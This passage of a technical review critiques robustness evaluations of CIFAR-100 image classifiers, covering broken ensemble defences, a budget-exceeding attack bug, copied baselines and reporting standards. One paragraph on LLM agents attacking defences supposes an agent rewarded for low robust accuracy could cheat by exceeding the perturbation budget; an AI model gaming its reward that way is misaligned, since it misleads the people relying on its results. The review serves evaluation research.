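3. For each class, take the median score across the layers, or the third-highest for a self-ensemble, and predict the class where this is largest.

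Take three invented classifiers, one of which an attacker has fooled, and use the median.

| | Oak | Maple | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, classifier A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Logits, classifier B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits, classifier C (fooled) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average predicts maple because of one enormous logit, while CrossMax predicts oak. CrossMax also makes the gradient much less useful. Maple's score of −1 comes from classifier B, so the gradient doesn't show how to change A's maple score, even though raising that score may be easier. When the order of the scores changes, a different classifier suddenly supplies the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan regard this constant switching as a strength.

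The defence used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. Three self-ensembles combined scored 48.16% without adversarial training. Light adversarial training with single-step attacks raised this to 51.28%, and a single adversarially trained self-ensemble scored 47.85%. All three figures come from 512 test images and the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks.

The same tables contain lower figures. For the combination without adversarial training, accuracy was 40.63% after the first of the two attacks and 37.32% after the second. The reported 48.16% is probably higher because the perturbed images were run through the network again, and fresh noise restored some correct answers. Neither way of counting is ideal. Counting a single success can credit the attack for a lucky draw of noise, while retesting can understate the attack, because it stops at its first success and may leave the image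 barely across the boundary. For the 51.28% network, the lower figure is 43.04%, practically level with the leading network on RobustBench. The claimed lead of nearly nine points therefore depended on the counting rule, even without a stronger attack.

### The re-evaluation and its error

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was reliable. (This is Jie Zhang, not the Zhang who proposed TRADES.) They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. The surface became much smoother when they held the noise fixed, so most of the spikes came from the noise.

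They also ran a unit test that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had designed for checking attacks. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples. The original evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time, so there was good reason to distrust its 48% figure even before anyone had broken the defence.

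Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images. They ran each evaluation ten times because of the noise. The figures below are from the first version of their paper, and each row adds one step to the attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 22.2 |
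| Average gradients over the noise | 19.5 |
| Continue the attack on the real defence | 12.5 |
| Restart that last stage several times | 0.3 |

Plain PGD with 500 small steps lowered accuracy 13 points further than AutoAttack did, probably because so many steps average out much of the noise. Designing the attack images on a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with a simple average lowered accuracy by another 12 points. Many of these images fooled the real defence, which points to gradient masking, because most of them should have failed if CrossMax had been making the network robust.

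The last row, which the abstract rounds to 1%, was wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that the perturbations had exceeded the allowed 8/255. Each run of PGD kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, as it should. But each new round started from the previous round's perturbed image and treated it as the original. After $n$ rounds the total change could therefore reach

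$$\|x^{(n)}-x\|_\infty\le n\varepsilon .$$

When Fort reran the code, he measured 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four.

The error was a factor of 10 according to the corrected paper, and up to 20 according to Fort. Both figures can be right. The code allowed 20 rounds, so an image could change by up to 160/255, which is 20 times the limit. The example image in Fort's note had changed by 83/255, about 10 times the limit.

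At the ceiling, the attack could have defeated any classifier. Once the budget reaches half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and with 100 equally common classes, no classifier can then label more than 1% of them correctly. At the rate Fort measured, the perturbations would have reached that size after about 17 rounds. The 0.3% result therefore doesn't show whether the defence was robust at 8/255.

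The original claim is still wrong despite the error. The rows down to 19.5% each seem to come from a single run of PGD, which stayed within the perturbation limit, and they already show that AutoAttack overstated robustness by 28 points. The 12.5% row is less certain because that stage started from images the attacker had already perturbed.

Fort contacted the team, and Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The corrected version of their paper gives 13.8%, or 13.6% for the best of two attacks. With only 100 test images, the 95% range from sampling error alone is wide, at roughly 7% to 21%, but still far below 48%.

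### What remains of the claim

Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness. Using a stronger self-ensemble with all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, he measured more than 20% robust accuracy under his own properly bounded attack. He calls this figure preliminary, and it is only an upper bound. He also doesn't say in his note how many images he tested. Even at 20%, the defence would be near the bottom of the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, though it would be an interesting result if a network with no adversarial training kept that accuracy under strong attacks.

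Zhang and colleagues could not test the 51.28% version because neither the larger models nor their training code was public. Nobody has refuted that figure, but there is little reason to rely on it. It leads the best leaderboard network by 8.6 points, while AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the closely related version by 34 points. Adversarial training may have made the 51.28% version more robust than the related one. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training helps little when the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained with a single-step attack.

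The defence's developers had also offered a different kind of evidence. They started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise the network's score for one class, and the result looked like that class to a person. When the class was apple, other networks also classified the image as an apple. The developers hypothesised that a network whose adversarial examples look meaningful will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues accept that robust networks often have this property but point out that the reverse need not hold, and this defence is a good counterexample. Large, unrestricted changes can produce a recognisable apple even if much smaller changes can still cause an error.

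Fort also objects to the benchmark because some of his successful attacks at 8/255 changed what people saw. At a lecture, he showed attacked images of a house and a sea, which the network classified as a road and a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same labels. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some perturbed images no longer look like their original class. But two chosen images and a short list of possible answers can't show how often this happens, and it would have to be very common to explain a drop from 48% to 14%.

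### Other ensembles

Many earlier defences combined several networks without adversarial training, usually by training them to make different mistakes. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that standard attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of such ensembles. Their attack reduced the accuracy of most of them to 0% or close to it on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual budget.

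These ensembles resist ordinary attacks partly because their members' gradients point in different directions and cancel when added together. An attacker doesn't need to fool every member, though. Suppose two networks give oak a probability of 0.5 and maple 0.4, and a third gives oak 0 and maple 0.95. Two of the three are right, but the averages are 0.33 for oak and 0.58 for maple, so the ensemble is wrong. MORA exploits this by giving more weight at each step to the members that are easiest to turn. For ensembles that take a majority vote, which has no useful gradient, Yu and colleagues replace each vote with

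$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau),\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

Dividing by such a small τ pushes the largest probability close to 1, so the result is nearly a vote but still has a gradient.

CrossMax was a sensible response to this weakness because it stops one member from dominating. However, it didn't make the members robust, and its gradients were harder to use.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) describes a combination of networks that has held up well. It applies a nonlinear adjustment to the logits to make the networks' confidence more useful in the mix, then mixes the leading CIFAR-100 network of Wang and colleagues with a ResNet-152 that is accurate on clean images but not robust. The combination labels 83.08% of clean images correctly, nearly eight points more than Wang and colleagues' network alone. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 41.91% under AutoAttack and 41.80% under the stronger attack from its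 designers' published evaluation, a difference of 11 images.

### MeanSparse

The network with the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard also starts from Wang and colleagues' network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add an operator before every activation function once training is over. For a signal $a$ whose channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training images, it gives

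$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the mean μ is 0 and the threshold ασ is 0.2, a signal of 0.15 becomes 0 and a signal of 0.25 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the correct class, but an attacker can exploit them. Blocking them raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

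Inside the blocked band, the operator's gradient is zero. This is why Amini and colleagues add the operator after training, when the network no longer has to learn through it. But an attacker's gradient has to pass through it too. A small push that would eventually move a signal out of the band has no visible effect at first, so PGD gets no gradient to follow in that direction.

BPDA removes the obstacle, and both forms of APGD with BPDA give 42.25%, which RobustBench lists as the network's best-known accuracy. This eliminates the claimed gain and puts the MeanSparse network 0.41 points below the one it modifies. That difference is only 41 images, which is not enough on its own to conclude that MeanSparse makes the network worse. By the paired test, it would be significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 440 images.

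The tuning may have made the problem worse. Amini and colleagues searched for the band width that gave the highest measured robustness without hurting clean accuracy. If the attack used in such a search can't handle zero gradients, the search will favour widths that mask the gradient, as with low values of β in TRADES.

MeanSparse, MixedNUTS and mixup inference are all add-ons to an adversarially trained network, and under stronger attacks all three score within about 1.5 points of that network alone. Adversarial training seems to supply nearly all of their robustness. An add-on may still be worthwhile for clean accuracy, as in MixedNUTS, but it can also reduce robustness. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to an adversarially trained network left it with almost none.

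### Who should carry the burden of proof

Anyone can check that an attack works, but a defender can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. For this reason, and because attacks have broken so many earlier defences, Zhang and colleagues want designers of new defences to try every plausible attack before claiming robustness.

Letting a claim stand until someone refutes it puts an open-ended burden on a few volunteers. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. He broke it by changing one line of its evaluation code. Its designers then added a component that their paper hadn't mentioned, and he broke the new version with another one-line change. After weeks of requests, he received a third version with about 300 lines of changes, which he broke by disabling a single line.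 An evaluator can't settle a claim about a defence that keeps changing, so the published code should define what the claim covers.

The reviewers could have spotted the problems in that paper's results without running any experiments. It reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, which has ten classes, at a budget of half the pixel range. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can exceed 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than on clean images (83%), although an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

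No amount of testing can rule out a better attack, so it is fair to object to putting the whole burden on the defender. A reasonable standard has to limit how much testing it requires. For a CIFAR-100 defence, it could require releasing the code and weights, passing a unit test with the attack, and running at least one attack that bypasses each unusual component. Work that meets this standard may still fail later, but readers would know how seriously to take it. A claim about unreleased models shouldn't gain credibility merely because nobody has been able to test it.

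Attackers also need to justify their claims, as the first version of Zhang and colleagues' result shows. A figure of 1% from a respected group is easy to believe, especially when earlier defences of the same kind have failed.

### How to check an attack

The error in that case would have been easy to catch with a separate program that knows nothing about the attack. The attack code saves its final images $x'_i$, and the checker reloads the test images $x_i$ from the original dataset and confirms that

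$$\max_i\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x'_i\le1.$$

Reloading the images is essential because the faulty code compared each perturbed image with a reference image that had changed. The checker should allow a tiny tolerance for rounding and run the saved images through the unmodified defence. If the defence is randomised, it should do this many times with fresh noise, because one wrong answer may be due to chance. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that mislabelled the same clean image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by repeatedly submitting the unchanged image.

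A network with well-established robustness is also a useful control. If new attack code lowers Wang and colleagues' larger network from 42.66% to, say, 20%, the most likely explanation is a bug, because other strong attacks have lowered that score only slightly. An undefended network is useful for the opposite check, since an attack that leaves it with much accuracy is too weak or broken. Running both controls on a few hundred images takes little compute.

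Publishing the perturbed images would let readers make these checks themselves. At one byte per pixel value, 10,000 CIFAR images take up only about 31 megabytes. Saving them this way requires rounding the values towards the original image, and the checker should confirm that the rounded images still fool the network.

### Can language models do this work?

Few people write adaptive attacks, and they can test only a fraction of new defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models could take over some of the work. They asked an agent (a language model that can write and run code by itself) to break a collection of published defences and a set of simplified ones resembling homework exercises. The agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger model, it broke fewer exercises (54%) but more real defences (21%),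 so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. A fixed program such as AutoAttack still can't do that analysis, but an agent can read a paper, guess the defence's weak point and write a new attack. The published success rates date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents can probably break more than 21%.

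Even an unreliable agent could be useful here, because its successes are easy to verify. If it breaks only one defence in five, each break that an independent checker confirms still leaves specialists one fewer false claim to investigate. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about a defence, because it shows only that one more attack didn't work. The checker also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent rewarded for low robust accuracy can achieve it by exceeding the perturbation budget, as careful human researchers once did by accident.

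## What papers report and what they leave out

Most readers know a defence only from its paper, because few have the computing power to test it themselves. To judge the result, they need to know how many test images the researchers attacked, what changes the attack could make to them, and who trained the networks in the comparison. These details are often in an appendix or a caption, and any of them can change a CIFAR-100 result by more than the gain reported in the abstract.

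### Three defence papers from 2026

Three papers published between April and June 2026 show how much evaluations still differ. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of an existing robust network with one that compares an image's features with a prototype, or typical set of features, for each class. Yanyun Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, propose a form of adversarial training called RAAT, which uses weaker perturbations on images near the decision boundary. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, train classifiers by reward: the network guesses a label and earns a point if it is right. (Neither Wang is the one who led the 2023 study of diffusion images.)

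Each of these papers departs from the usual test in a way that readers can trace through its own figures. Because the papers are not a random sample, they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

| | Prototype layer | RAAT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 networks | WideResNet-28-10, 34-20, 70-16 | ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 | CNNs with 4 and 6 layers, ResNet-18 |
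| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, default 8/255 | ℓ2, 7.0 |
| Main attacks | APGD with 40 steps, Square, attacks on two stand-ins | PGD-10, PGD-100, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack | PGD with 250 steps |
| Test images | 2,500 | No subset stated in the main text | 10,000 |
| Runs per method | One figure, no spread | Average of three in the main comparison | One figure, no spread |
| Stopping point | Two epochs of fine-tuning | Checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy | 100 epochs, or 2,000 with rewards |
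| Baselines | Published networks, re-tested | Four retrained, most others copied | All retrained |
| Code | No link | Public | No link in the main text |

The paper with the most careful method differs from row to row. RAAT reports repeated runs and has public code, the prototype paper includes attacks designed against its own defence, and Zou and colleagues trained every network in their comparison themselves.

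### A quarter of the test set

Kai Wang had a single graphics card, so he attacked 2,500 of the 10,000 test images and cut APGD from 100 steps to 40. He also left out FAB, which he considered too weak against these networks. He tested the original networks the same way, and he warns that all his robust accuracies are about half a percentage point above RobustBench's.

| Original network | Robust accuracy before | With the new layer | Gain in images |
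|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (diffusion study) | 42.7 | 43.1 | about 10 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Cui) | 38.6 | 39.4 | about 20 |
| WideResNet-34-20 (Jia) | 31.5 | 33.3 | about 45 |

If the results from the old and new layers differed on 12% of the images, the rate assumed earlier for two leaderboard networks, only the gain of 45 images would pass the paired test. The results may differ less often because the layers share all the earlier parts of the network, but the gain of 10 images would pass only if they differed on fewer than about 26 images.

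The subset also seems to be harder than the full test set. The WideResNet-70-16 labels 75.22% of all clean test images correctly but 73.6% of those in the subset, and Cui's network drops from 73.85% to 73.1%. This may explain why neither network shows the half-point excess. Under attack, the WideResNet-70-16 scores 42.7%, compared with 42.67% on RobustBench, and Cui's network scores 38.6%, compared with 39.18%. The harder images lower these scores and the shorter attack raises them, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

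Identical settings don't guarantee an equally strong attack on both layers. The original layer responds smoothly to changes in the image, so 40 steps may be nearly enough. The new one sorts images by predicted class before computing some of its prototypes, so a small change to an image can suddenly move a prototype. To address this problem, Kai Wang prepares attacks on two stand-ins, the original layer and a smooth version of the new one, and tries the resulting images on the real defence. He also runs the Square attack.

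He defines the final score as the minimum accuracy across these attacks. Taken literally, this is the accuracy under the single strongest attack, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The difference is negligible for the original networks, where targeted APGD breaks almost every image that the other attacks break. It could be larger for the new layer, because attacks on different stand-ins may break different images. Part of the reported gains would then come from the scoring rule.

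The prototypes cause a further difficulty. Some of them are averages over the images in the current batch, so the label of one image can depend on which others the network sees at the same time. With 100 equally common classes and batches of 64, the size used in fine-tuning, the chance that no other image has the same predicted class is

$$0.99^{63}\approx 0.53.$$

In more than half of cases, the batch prototype for an image's predicted class is just that image's own features. Kai Wang found that a version with only batch prototypes wasn't truly robust, so he added stable prototypes from the whole training set. But anyone who repeats his test still needs to know the batch size and image order, which don't affect an ordinary classifier.

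### Another budget

Zou and colleagues allow their main attack an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a budget in this norm can't be compared directly with 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74.$$

An ℓ2 budget of 7.0 includes every perturbation that the usual CIFAR-100 test allows, along with many about four times as large. It is 14 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10.

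A network should score lower with this budget than in the usual test. On CIFAR-100, the best of the six-layer networks scored 25.51%, close to the 25.65% that RAAT's ResNet-18 scored under AutoAttack. A reader comparing the two numbers could easily think the networks were about equally robust.

The attack also left 30.65% accuracy on a ResNet-18 that Zou and colleagues had pre-trained and then trained on CIFAR-100 with no defence. They attribute such results to the smoother representations of deeper networks. A more likely explanation is that the attack failed, since AutoAttack succeeded on every image when Lorenz and colleagues tested it at 8/255 on an undefended CIFAR-100 network.

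The results on CIFAR-10 confirm that the attack was too weak. The table gives robust accuracy for four versions of the six-layer network, trained with ordinary labels or rewards, and with or without adversarial training. The transfer row gives the lowest accuracy on images prepared against any one of the four.

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Labels | Rewards | Labels, adversarial | Rewards, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
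| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| Best transfer attack, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.81 | 7.92 | 5.74 | 22.56 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 | 25.08 | 38.49 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42 | 16.71 | 24.87 | 36.27 |
| Square | 11.60 | 11.96 | 19.55 | 32.41 |

The headline result is a rise in reported robust accuracy from 5% to 56% when rewards replace ordinary labels. The transfer attack, with the same budget, reduces the reward-trained network's accuracy to 7.92%, so its robust accuracy at that budget can't be higher than that. Its lead over ordinary training is at most about three points, and under APGD it is 1.29 points.

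Zou and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They conclude that training with rewards makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but doesn't remove them, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combined version is more accurate than both networks trained with labels under every attack in the table. But Square lowers its accuracy almost four points more than APGD with cross-entropy does, and to three points below the 35.4% left by targeted APGD. RobustBench flags any network for which the gap between Square and targeted APGD exceeds 0.2 points, so the combined version still needs a test with attacks designed for it.

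Much smaller differences in budget can matter too. The leaderboard entries with a limit of 0.031 allow each pixel value to change by 7.9 of its 255 levels instead of 8. The LBGAT network with α = 6 falls from 60.64% clean accuracy to 29.33% under this limit, or about four points per level. At that rate, allowing the full 8 levels would lower its accuracy by about another 0.4 points. This estimate is rough because accuracy needn't fall evenly, but the networks ranked 19th to 22nd on the leaderboard are only 0.12 points apart.

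### One score for two accuracies

RAAT aims to improve clean and robust accuracy together. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Yanyun Wang and colleagues weakened the training perturbations only for images that an attack could already flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Robust accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy rose. They therefore use smaller perturbations on such images and add a second loss term. This term takes two altered copies of a photograph, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, attacks both to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$, and asks that

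$$f\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big)\approx\lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x).$$

The prediction for a blend of the two attacked images should match the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked images.

The RAAT paper compares RAAT with nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100 by the plain average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The table below gives the top six, along with the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$, which falls sharply when either is low. The paper uses the harmonic mean in a later comparison but not in this one, so the values here are calculated from the two accuracies.

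| Method (ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | 58.53 | 25.65 | 42.09 | 35.67 |
| MAIL | 60.74 | 22.44 | 41.59 | 32.77 |
| ADR | 56.54 | 26.42 | 41.48 | 36.01 |
| HAT | 59.19 | 23.75 | 41.47 | 33.90 |
| TE | 56.45 | 26.30 | 41.38 | 35.88 |
| PIAT | 56.04 | 26.09 | 41.07 | 35.60 |

RAAT is first by the average, third by the harmonic mean and fourth by robust accuracy. None of these rankings is wrong, but they answer different questions. If an attacker alters a share $s$ of the images that a classifier receives, its expected accuracy is

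$$(1-s)\,a_{\text{clean}}+s\,a_{\text{robust}}.$$

The plain average is the case $s=0.5$, where half the images are attacked. With these figures, MAIL is the best of the ten methods when the attacked share is below about 41%, and ADR is the best above about 72%. RAAT leads only between those shares, and few real systems would face that many attacks.

The average of clean and robust accuracy can rank an undefended network above a defended one. An undefended PreActResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of about 73% on CIFAR-100. If AutoAttack succeeds on every image, the network's average is still 36.5%, higher than the averages of two of the eleven earlier defences that Yanyun Wang and colleagues list for that architecture. Its harmonic mean is zero, so the harmonic mean is safer if a paper needs a single number. A paper can avoid the problem entirely by reporting both accuracies and not ranking defences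 by either.

The main RAAT table combines results from different networks. In each column, the last row for each dataset gives the improvement of the better of two versions, RAAT and RAAT++, over the best of four baselines. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the gain under Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from RAAT++, whose clean accuracy is only 53.12%, while the results for clean images and AutoAttack come from RAAT. No single network has all the listed improvements. The improvements are also relative, so "+6.23%" is a rise from 27.27% to 28.97%, or 1.70 points, and the 1.02% under AutoAttack is 0.26 points.

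The best evidence for RAAT comes from an experiment in which Yanyun Wang and colleagues added it to the code of an earlier method, ReBAT, because this result doesn't depend on a merged score. On a PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.60% to 28.08%. The robust gain is small enough to be chance if each figure comes from a single run, but both accuracies improved.

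### Copied baselines

Retraining every competitor takes a lot of computing time, so most papers copy at least some results from earlier ones. In the ResNet-18 comparison, the scores for all nine earlier methods were copied. Yanyun Wang and colleagues disclose this and note that many of these methods use helpful additions that plain RAAT lacks.

Their two comparisons on CIFAR-100 show how unreliable copied scores can be. With a ResNet-18, MAIL has 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy, and ranks second of ten by the average. With a PreActResNet-18, it has 46.50% and 16.70%, and ranks last of twelve. The architectures are nearly the same, so most of this difference probably comes from the training settings or the choice of checkpoint in the papers that supplied the figures. The same new method could appear to beat MAIL by half a point or by more than ten, depending on which figures its designers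 copied.

Two other methods, MMA and SOVR, each have the same clean and robust accuracies in both comparisons. Two different architectures are unlikely to agree to the second decimal on both measures. One set of results probably appears under two architectures, with at least one heading naming the wrong one.

Copying can also leave out a strong baseline. Pan and Yao used plain PGD training with weight averaging and label smoothing, and their ResNet-18 reached 57.62% clean accuracy and 26.90% under AutoAttack. The average of the two figures is 42.26%, slightly above RAAT's 42.09%, so a well-tuned version of the oldest method would have come first in a table of ten newer ones. This doesn't show that RAAT adds nothing, because Pan and Yao's recipe includes more than plain PGD training.

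### Baselines with less training

A paper can retrain all its baselines and still treat them unequally. Zou and colleagues trained with labels for 100 epochs and with rewards for 2,000. They needed the longer schedule because a network learns nothing from an image unless it happens to guess the right label. Half of its guesses are completely random, and the other half follow its own probabilities. If it gives the correct label a probability $p_y$, the average loss on one CIFAR-100 image is

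$$-\Big(\frac{0.5}{100}+0.5\,p_y\Big)\log p_y.$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss multiplied by the chance of a correct guess. At the start, $p_y$ is about 0.01, so an image contributes to training about once in 100 epochs. Once the network is confident, the chance is about one half. An image learned early could therefore make up to ten times as many contributions over 2,000 epochs as it would in 100 epochs of ordinary training. This extra training may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of network, and a longer run with ordinary labels would help show how much.

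The adversarially trained baseline was also weak. Zou and colleagues trained it against single-step perturbations of 3/255, less than half the usual budget. On CIFAR-100 it scored 2.83% under their main attack, compared with 2.53% for the undefended network. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how the new method would compare with standard adversarial training at 8/255.

Kai Wang's comparison has a milder form of the same problem. He gave his new layers two extra epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, using a recent loss function from Cui and colleagues, but gave the original networks none. The gain was largest for Jia's network, the weakest of the three, and smaller for Cui's. This is consistent with part of the gain coming from the newer loss, although weak networks are also generally easier to improve. Giving the original layers the same two epochs would settle the question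 and would take little compute, since fine-tuning changes only the end of the network.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Robustness papers report the clean accuracy of their own networks, but rarely that of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, adds this missing baseline for 184 of the 186 robust networks that he took from RobustBench. He subtracts the ordinary network's clean accuracy $r$ from the robust network's clean accuracy $a_m$:

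$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m,r)=a_m-r.$$

On CIFAR-100, the 38 robust networks trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 17.47 points. The average gap is 13.96 points for the ten that could be compared with a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. For the other 28, Bunzel used the closest architecture he could find.

The gaps in clean accuracy that Bunzel reports for CIFAR-100 are probably too large, because he seems to have measured them against a CIFAR-10 model. He puts the MeanSparse network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 20.21 points below its reference. That makes the reference 95.34%, the accuracy he gives elsewhere for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. His largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points, fits the same error, since Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 without extra photographs has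 a clean accuracy of 60.86%, exactly 34.48 points below 95.34%.

The CIFAR-100 comparison therefore seems to use a CIFAR-10 figure for at least these two networks, and probably for every WideResNet-70-16 on the list (there are at least five). If their reference were 80.75%, Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the average gap would shrink from 17.5 to about 15.5 points. The exact matches don't include any WideResNet-70-16, so 14 points is the more dependable estimate.

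That estimate covers only ten networks, and it compares robust and ordinary networks matched only by architecture. Cui's WideResNet-28-10 has the smallest gap, 6.90 points, but it trained on 50 million synthetic images that the ordinary network didn't have. An ordinary network trained on the same images might be more accurate, in which case the accuracy lost to robustness would be larger. Training the missing ordinary networks takes little compute by the standards of this field, because it needs no attacks.

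Bunzel reports the loss in clean accuracy separately from the gain in robust accuracy, arguing that any single score hides information. That is the right choice for someone deciding whether to use a robust network. Even if the average looks good, a company that expects almost no attacks may not want to lose 14 points of clean accuracy.

### Scores that outlast their corrections

In a July 2026 paper, Bunzel also names MeanSparse as the most robust network on both CIFAR lists, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. Both figures come from RobustBench's AutoAttack column. Stronger attacks had already lowered the scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, as shown in the leaderboard's column for best known robust accuracy, and other networks lead both lists. The mistake hardly affects his results, which concern clean accuracy.

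Scoreboards that collect numbers from papers are even slower to change. HyperAI's page for attacks on CIFAR-100 still listed 51.28% and 47.85% for the self-ensemble defence after tailored attacks had broken a closely related version. The page accurately repeats what the original paper reported, but a listing there is no evidence that a score has held up. A new defence that would look like a failure beside 51.28% might look like a breakthrough beside the 42.67% that RobustBench's top-ranked network scores under AutoAttack.

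### What a CIFAR-100 paper should report

Most of these problems would be visible at once if papers gave a few more details:

- **Test images and outcomes.** Give the number of images and publish the result for each one. A gain of 0.4 points on 2,500 images is only ten images.
- **Norm, budget and an undefended control.** An attack that leaves an undefended network with 30.65% accuracy is too weak to test a defended one.
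- **The lowest accuracy from any attack,** counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds. One network scored 55.77% under PGD and 7.92% under a transfer attack with the same budget.
- **Clean and robust accuracy separately, in percentage points.** RAAT ranks first, third or fourth depending on how the two are combined.
- **The origin of every baseline,** including its architecture and training recipe. MAIL came second in one table and last in another.
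- **Equal extra training.** If a new layer gets two more epochs, the old layer should get them too.
- **Runs and checkpoint rule.** The choice of checkpoint alone changed Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result by nearly seven points.
- **An ordinary network of the same architecture, tested on the same dataset.** A CIFAR-10 reference can add nearly 15 points to the apparent cost of robustness on CIFAR-100.
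- **The date and column of any leaderboard score.** MeanSparse has 44.78% in one column and 42.25% in the other.
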